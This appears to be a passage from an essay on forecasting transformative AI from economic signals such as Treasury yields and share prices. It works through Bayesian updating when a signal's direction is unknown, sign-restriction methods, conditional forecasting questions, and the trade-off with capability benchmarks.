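What the forecaster learned about the models affects how they interpret the next observation. The table shows the effect of yields falling in several separate periods, assuming that the same model applies throughout and that yields would have an independent 50% chance of falling in each period if transformative AI were not approaching.

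| Falls in a row | Forecast, starting with equal weights | Forecast, starting with 80% on model A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 36.8% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| 4 | 58.5% | 36.3% |

The forecaster who began with 80% on model A lowers their probability of transformative AI after the first fall, leaves it unchanged after the second, and raises it after the third and fourth. This is consistent, because each fall also makes model B more credible. If a fall is followed by a rise, a forecaster who started with equal weights ends with a 21.5% probability of transformative AI, since neither model predicts alternating movements as well as a coin toss does. A signal of unknown direction can therefore become informative if it keeps moving the same way.

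This calculation depends heavily on the coin-toss assumption. Inflation or heavy government borrowing can push yields in one direction for years, so a run of similar movements is much more likely in an ordinary economy than the table implies. The falls around model releases are also hard to treat as separate observations, because many of the windows overlap.

Without this assumption, two careful forecasters can disagree permanently. Suppose that, after many years, 80% of all movements in yields have been falls, as model B predicts if transformative AI is coming. Both forecasters began with a 30% forecast of transformative AI, and both see a 30% chance that ordinary economic forces would produce such a record. One gave model B a 20% probability, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.3 and the forecast falls to 22%. The other gave it 80%, and that forecast rises to 53%. More data of the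 same kind will not bring them together, because they already agree on how often yields fall and disagree about what that implies about transformative AI.

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves a much stronger version of this result. In the standard theory, two people who see the same endless stream of evidence end up agreeing if they know how the evidence relates to the truth. The paper lets them be slightly unsure about this relation, including whether a signal counts for or against a hypothesis, and shows that an arbitrarily small doubt can make both people almost certain that they will never agree. The survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes an extreme example in which each person knows that any sequence of signals that seems informative to them will seem uninformative to the other.

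The result does not hold for every kind of doubt, because it depends on how much probability people give to very unlikely records. If this probability shrinks fast enough, as it does under a normal distribution, agreement survives. Where agreement fails, the two people's beliefs can still stay close for a long time before moving apart. For economic signals of AI, the doubt about direction is large and the record is short, so forecasters are unlikely to settle their disagreements with new data unless they also resolve their disagreement about models.

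### Size without direction

A forecaster who does not know which way a signal should move can still use the size of the move. Suppose the chance of a large change in yields, up or down, is 0.5 over some period if transformative AI is coming and 0.2 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, so a large change raises a 30% forecast to 51.7%. If there is no large change, the forecast drops to 21.1%.

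This reasoning works when one of several models is right and nobody knows which. It works much less well when several forces act at once, because they may cancel out. With an EIS of exactly one, for example, news of faster growth does not move share prices, however large the increase. In Caleb Maresca's model of frightened workers, whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution, yields barely move even though growth rises sharply. If that model is right, stable bond yields are little evidence that transformative AI is far off.

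Bond markets are sometimes volatile for reasons unrelated to AI, so large movements also need a baseline. Andrews and Farboodi provide one by comparing model release dates with random dates. Apart from short stretches early in the window, the S&P 500, Nvidia's share price and Treasury trading volume behaved around releases much as they did at other times. Treasury yields, however, fell further than they did around most sets of random dates, most clearly at longer maturities and in the shorter window. Even a forecaster with no view on which way yields should move can therefore treat the size of the falls as some evidence that bond investors reacted to the releases.

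A very large movement in a signal can also mean something different from a small one in the same direction. Acemoglu and his co-authors give the example of a university president who has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Two more papers in that journal would strengthen a candidate's case for promotion, but 2,000 more would make the president doubt that the journal is so selective. Similarly, a rise of half a percentage point in real yields might reflect hopes about AI, whereas a rise of five points in a week would suggest that investors feared a default or that the market had stopped working.

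### Patterns across several signals

Two signals of unknown direction can be informative together if their directions depend on the same unknown. For example, better software should raise both chip rents and electricity use if ε is above one and lower both if it is below one. Suppose that if transformative AI is coming, each signal independently has a 0.8 chance of moving in the direction that ε implies, and that if it is not, each is independently as likely to rise as to fall. If a forecaster thinks the two cases for ε are equally likely, a movement in either signal alone leaves a 30% forecast unchanged. If both move the same way, the forecast rises to 36.8%, and if they move in opposite directions, it falls to 21.5%. In practice, an ordinary AI boom would also raise both together, so observing both signals would be less informative than these figures suggest.

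Macroeconomists use a more developed version of this idea, called sign restrictions. They specify in advance which combination of movements each kind of news should cause, then infer from the actual movements which news arrived. *Spillovers of US Interest Rates* (2021) applies a simple form of the method, which Jarociński and Karadi developed for Federal Reserve meetings. If interest rates rise and share prices fall, the Fed has tightened policy more than investors expected. If both rise, investors have learned from the Fed that the economy is stronger than they thought.

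Cieslak and Pang extend the method to four kinds of news, using the S&P 500 and the yields on two-, five- and ten-year Treasury bonds.

| News | Share prices | Bond yields | Bonds that react most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth will be faster | Up | Up | Short and medium term |
| The Fed will keep interest rates lower | Up | Down | Short term |
| Investors demand more for bearing interest-rate risk | Down | Up | Long term |
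| Investors want more protection against bad times | Down | Down | Long term |

They first separate the unexpected part of each day's movements from the part that the previous day's movements predict. They then treat the unexpected part as a mixture of the four kinds of news. Many different mixtures fit the data equally well, so they generate mixtures at random and keep 1,000 that obey the rules in the table.

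One of their results shows how an asset can seem not to react to important news. From 1994 to 2017, American shares rose by nearly 0.3% more on days of Fed announcements than on other days, but ten-year Treasury bonds returned about the same on both. By their estimate, a smaller premium for interest-rate risk added 0.08% to the bond return on announcement days, and easier policy added 0.03%. Investors also wanted less protection against bad times, which lowered bond prices and cancelled most of the gain, so a forecaster looking only at bonds would have missed these changes.

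Applied to AI, a similar table could narrow down the explanations for a movement in prices.

| | Long-term real yields rise | Long-term real yields fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Share prices rise** | Faster growth, with an EIS above one | Slower growth, with an EIS below one; safer government debt; less fear of extinction; fear of displacement |
| **Share prices fall** | Faster growth, with an EIS below one; more fear of extinction | Slower growth, with an EIS above one |

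Around model releases, yields fell and share prices moved roughly as they do on random dates, which puts the evidence on the boundary between the two cells on the right. This rules out very little, because the evidence would fit either safer government debt, if share prices hardly responded to it, or lower expected growth with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) close to one.

The method relies on assumed rules, and economists dispute whether one of them, Cieslak and Pang's rule that good growth news raises share prices, holds for transformative AI. The method also produces a range of possible answers and does not identify the mechanism behind any of them. For instance, it does not show whether investors demand a higher premium because they have become more cautious or because the future has become more uncertain.

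Their growth rule would also fit transformative AI badly. It assumes that the effect of growth news fades over time, so short- and medium-term yields react most. If investors expected explosive growth to begin in ten years, the longest yields would react most. The method could then misclassify hopes about AI as a reduced desire for protection, because both would raise share prices and long-term yields.

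Different kinds of news can have similar effects, which makes them hard to tell apart. *Disentangling the Distributional Effects of Financial Shocks in the Euro Area* (2025) describes this problem for disruptions to lending and rises in uncertainty, which tend to move the economy and financial markets in the same direction. Researchers have tried to separate the two by assuming that each has a larger effect on certain indicators, but these assumptions may be wrong. Forecasters of AI face the same difficulty with hopes of explosive growth and fears of extinction. Both raise real interest rates, and both lower share prices if the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) is below one.

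Forecasters can also measure the type of news separately from prices. *The macroeconomic effects of AI uncertainty* (2026) builds an index of uncertainty about AI from newspaper articles and separates it statistically from other coverage of AI. A rise in this uncertainty lowers share prices, hours worked and wages. A forecaster could use such an index to check whether uncertainty was rising when yields fell. But the index is based on what journalists wrote, and bond investors may have worried about something else.

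### Ratios that remove a disputed influence

If two assets share an influence whose direction or size is uncertain, dividing one price by the other removes that influence. Andrews and Farboodi used the ratio between the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds to remove the effect of possible extinction or unlimited abundance. Comparing AI firms with other firms works in a similar way, because both groups share the economy's discount rate.

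Researchers can test whether AI is making government debt safer by comparing the yields on company and government bonds. If good news about AI improved the government's finances more than companies' finances, government yields should fall further than company yields, widening the gap between them. Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern. Around releases that brought forecasts of advanced AI forward, company yields also fell, and the gap narrowed slightly, though by no more than chance could explain. The gap widened around releases that pushed forecasts back. They warn that AI news may also change the risk of lending to companies that have bet heavily on AI, which could hide a change in the government's risk.

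A ratio can also remove the information a forecaster most wants. The Treasury ratio, for example, would not change even if investors became convinced that extinction was likely. Two assets also rarely differ in only one respect. The Treasury ratio depends on expected inflation too, so a forecaster who uses it replaces one uncertain influence with another.

### Stating the direction in advance

All these methods fail if the forecaster chooses the model after seeing the data. An AI enthusiast who sees yields fall might adopt model B and raise the forecast from 30% to 40.7%. If yields had risen instead, the enthusiast could have adopted model A, which gives a rise the same 0.8 probability, and reached 40.7% again. A sceptic who always picked the less favourable model would get 14.6% either way. Neither has learned anything from the bond market. A forecaster who knows the forecast will be 40.7%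 whichever way yields move should hold that forecast before they move.

The debate about model releases carries some risk of fitting explanations to a known result. Andrews and Farboodi note that other economists proposed frightened workers, wealthy savers and safer government debt as explanations for a fall in yields that an earlier draft had already reported. The explanations may still be right, since each builds on older economic theory. But the fall itself is weak evidence for them, and their predictions about other data, such as the gap between company and government yields, are a better test.

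A useful prediction would include the expected direction, how large a movement counts, and the date by which it should happen. If the direction depends on the stage of the transition, the prediction also needs a marker for when the stage changes. For example, a forecaster might count a rise in the capital-output ratio as weak evidence for transformative AI until output per worker has grown by more than 5% for a full year, and count a fall as evidence after that. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab does part of this by fixing a direction and thresholds for each indicator before testing it.

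Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans. They suggest that officials revise any assumption that transformative AI is far off if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI does more than half of the work in AI research. Both triggers concern what AI can do, so their direction is clear. A trigger based on a disputed economic signal would also have to specify the economic model under which that signal counts as evidence of approaching transformative AI.

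A forecaster who commits to a single direction for a signal may choose the wrong one. Nordhaus and the Stanford lab each predicted where the capital-output ratio would end up, and they reached opposite conclusions. The Stanford tracker would also count a large enough fall in real interest rates as contradictory evidence, even if frightened workers had caused the fall and transformative AI was close.

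A forecaster can reduce this risk by writing down weights, such as 80% on model A and 20% on model B, and then accepting the result of the calculation. The weights also need a review date. A forecaster who decided in 2019, based on decades of data, to watch interest rates only around Fed meetings would have missed the whole rise since 2020.

### When to drop a signal

Dropping a signal is the simplest response to uncertainty about its direction, and often makes little difference to the forecast. With 60% weight on model A and 40% on model B, a fall in yields lowers a 30% forecast only to 27.4%. With the weights reversed, it raises the forecast to 32.4%. Most forecasters' estimates would shift by more than this if they reconsidered the same evidence.

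If a forecaster puts 80% on either model, the forecast moves by about seven or eight points, which may justify the effort. Dropping a signal also loses more information than a single observation suggests, because a forecaster who stops watching yields cannot notice that they keep moving the same way, use the size of their movements, or combine them with share prices. It makes more sense to drop a signal from the headline score but keep recording it.

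The case for dropping a signal is strongest when its direction changes with the stage of the transition and that change would be hard to see. The capital-output ratio, which the Stanford lab left out, fits this description. The case for dropping real interest rates is weaker, because economists can reduce the doubt about their direction by studying who owns bonds and how those people save.

### Asking forecasters conditional questions

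Forecasters can also work out the direction themselves by estimating how likely transformative AI is at different levels of a signal. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that the ten-year real yield will be above 4% at the end of 2028. The forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI within ten years at 45% if yields are above that level and 20% if they are not. These answers imply an overall forecast of 30%. They also imply that high yields are about twice as likely if transformative AI is coming within ten years (60%) as if it is not (31%), so for this forecaster the expected direction is up.

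We can use this arithmetic to find inconsistent answers. If the same person gave 45% and 35%, their overall forecast would have to be 39%, so someone who still said 30% would have to change one of the answers.

Averaging a group's forecasts can hide the most useful information, which is how much people disagree about a signal's direction. Suppose two forecasters both put the overall chance of transformative AI at 30%. One gives 45% if yields are high and 20% if they are not, while the other gives 15% and 40%. The average is 30% in both cases, as if yields did not matter, although both forecasters think they matter a lot. Organisers should therefore publish the individual answers as well as the average.

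The wording also has to distinguish observing a high yield from causing one. Sarma and colleagues want conditional questions that help officials choose, such as how timelines would change under different investment policies. If the government pushed yields above 4% by borrowing more, data centres would become more expensive to finance, which might delay transformative AI. But if yields rose above 4% for reasons nobody had identified, the rise might be a sign that investors expected transformative AI sooner.

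The main practical obstacle is that few people are willing to answer. Andrews and Farboodi report that a Metaculus question about when world output will grow by more than 30% in a year had only 144 participants in June 2026, while their main question about advanced AI had over 1,900. Conditional versions would probably attract even fewer. Forecasters also wait years to learn whether they were right about transformative AI, and if the condition never occurs, nobody can score that part of the forecast. A question about how the Metaculus date for advanced AI will move by next year, given a rise in yields, would at least resolve soon.

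### The case for watching AI capabilities instead

A sceptic could reasonably ask why forecasters should use signals that need such careful interpretation when they can test what AI systems can do. The direction of these tests is known, because completing longer and harder tasks without help means transformative AI is closer on almost any account. Researchers can also run them on the day a model comes out, and the results do not depend on the EIS, who owns bonds, or whether bond traders have an opinion about AI.

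Sarma and colleagues agree that such measures deserve more investment, but they describe serious weaknesses. Models often score near the maximum on leading tests within two years of release, after which a better model cannot score much higher. Test questions also leak into companies' training data, and developers have an incentive to improve their scores on well-known tests. Sarma and colleagues propose tests with new questions every month, questions that a program generates during the test, and questions that evaluators keep secret.

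These weaknesses can make the direction of a capability measure uncertain. Acemoglu and his co-authors give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but residue in every building in the country would suggest faulty instruments. Similarly, a model whose score jumps from 40% to 99% on an old test might be much more capable, or the answers might have been in its training data. Evaluators can usually find out by writing a new test, an option economists do not have with the bond market.

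According to Sarma and colleagues, the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains is how much AI is speeding up AI research. Frontier laboratories are best placed to measure this, but competition and worries about regulation or reputation may keep them from sharing the results. Outsiders may then have to rely on indirect evidence, including how much the companies spend and borrow.

Capability measures also don't show whether anyone uses the technology or who gains from it, and some decisions depend on that information. Sarma and colleagues recommend that capability results guide safety and security measures, while policies for workers can respond to displacement and changes in productivity as they appear. A government deciding when to extend unemployment benefits would learn more from data on the hiring of young workers than from a test score, even if the test better predicted the arrival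 of transformative AI.

The sceptic's case is therefore strong on timing, where good capability measures should get most of the weight. Economic signals add to them only if they contain information those measures lack. Suppose a model release has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises a 30% forecast to 46%. Yields then fall. With 80% on model B, the likelihood ratio for the fall is 1.36, which would raise the forecast to 54%. But if yields fell only because bond traders had read about the same release, the forecast should stay at 46%.
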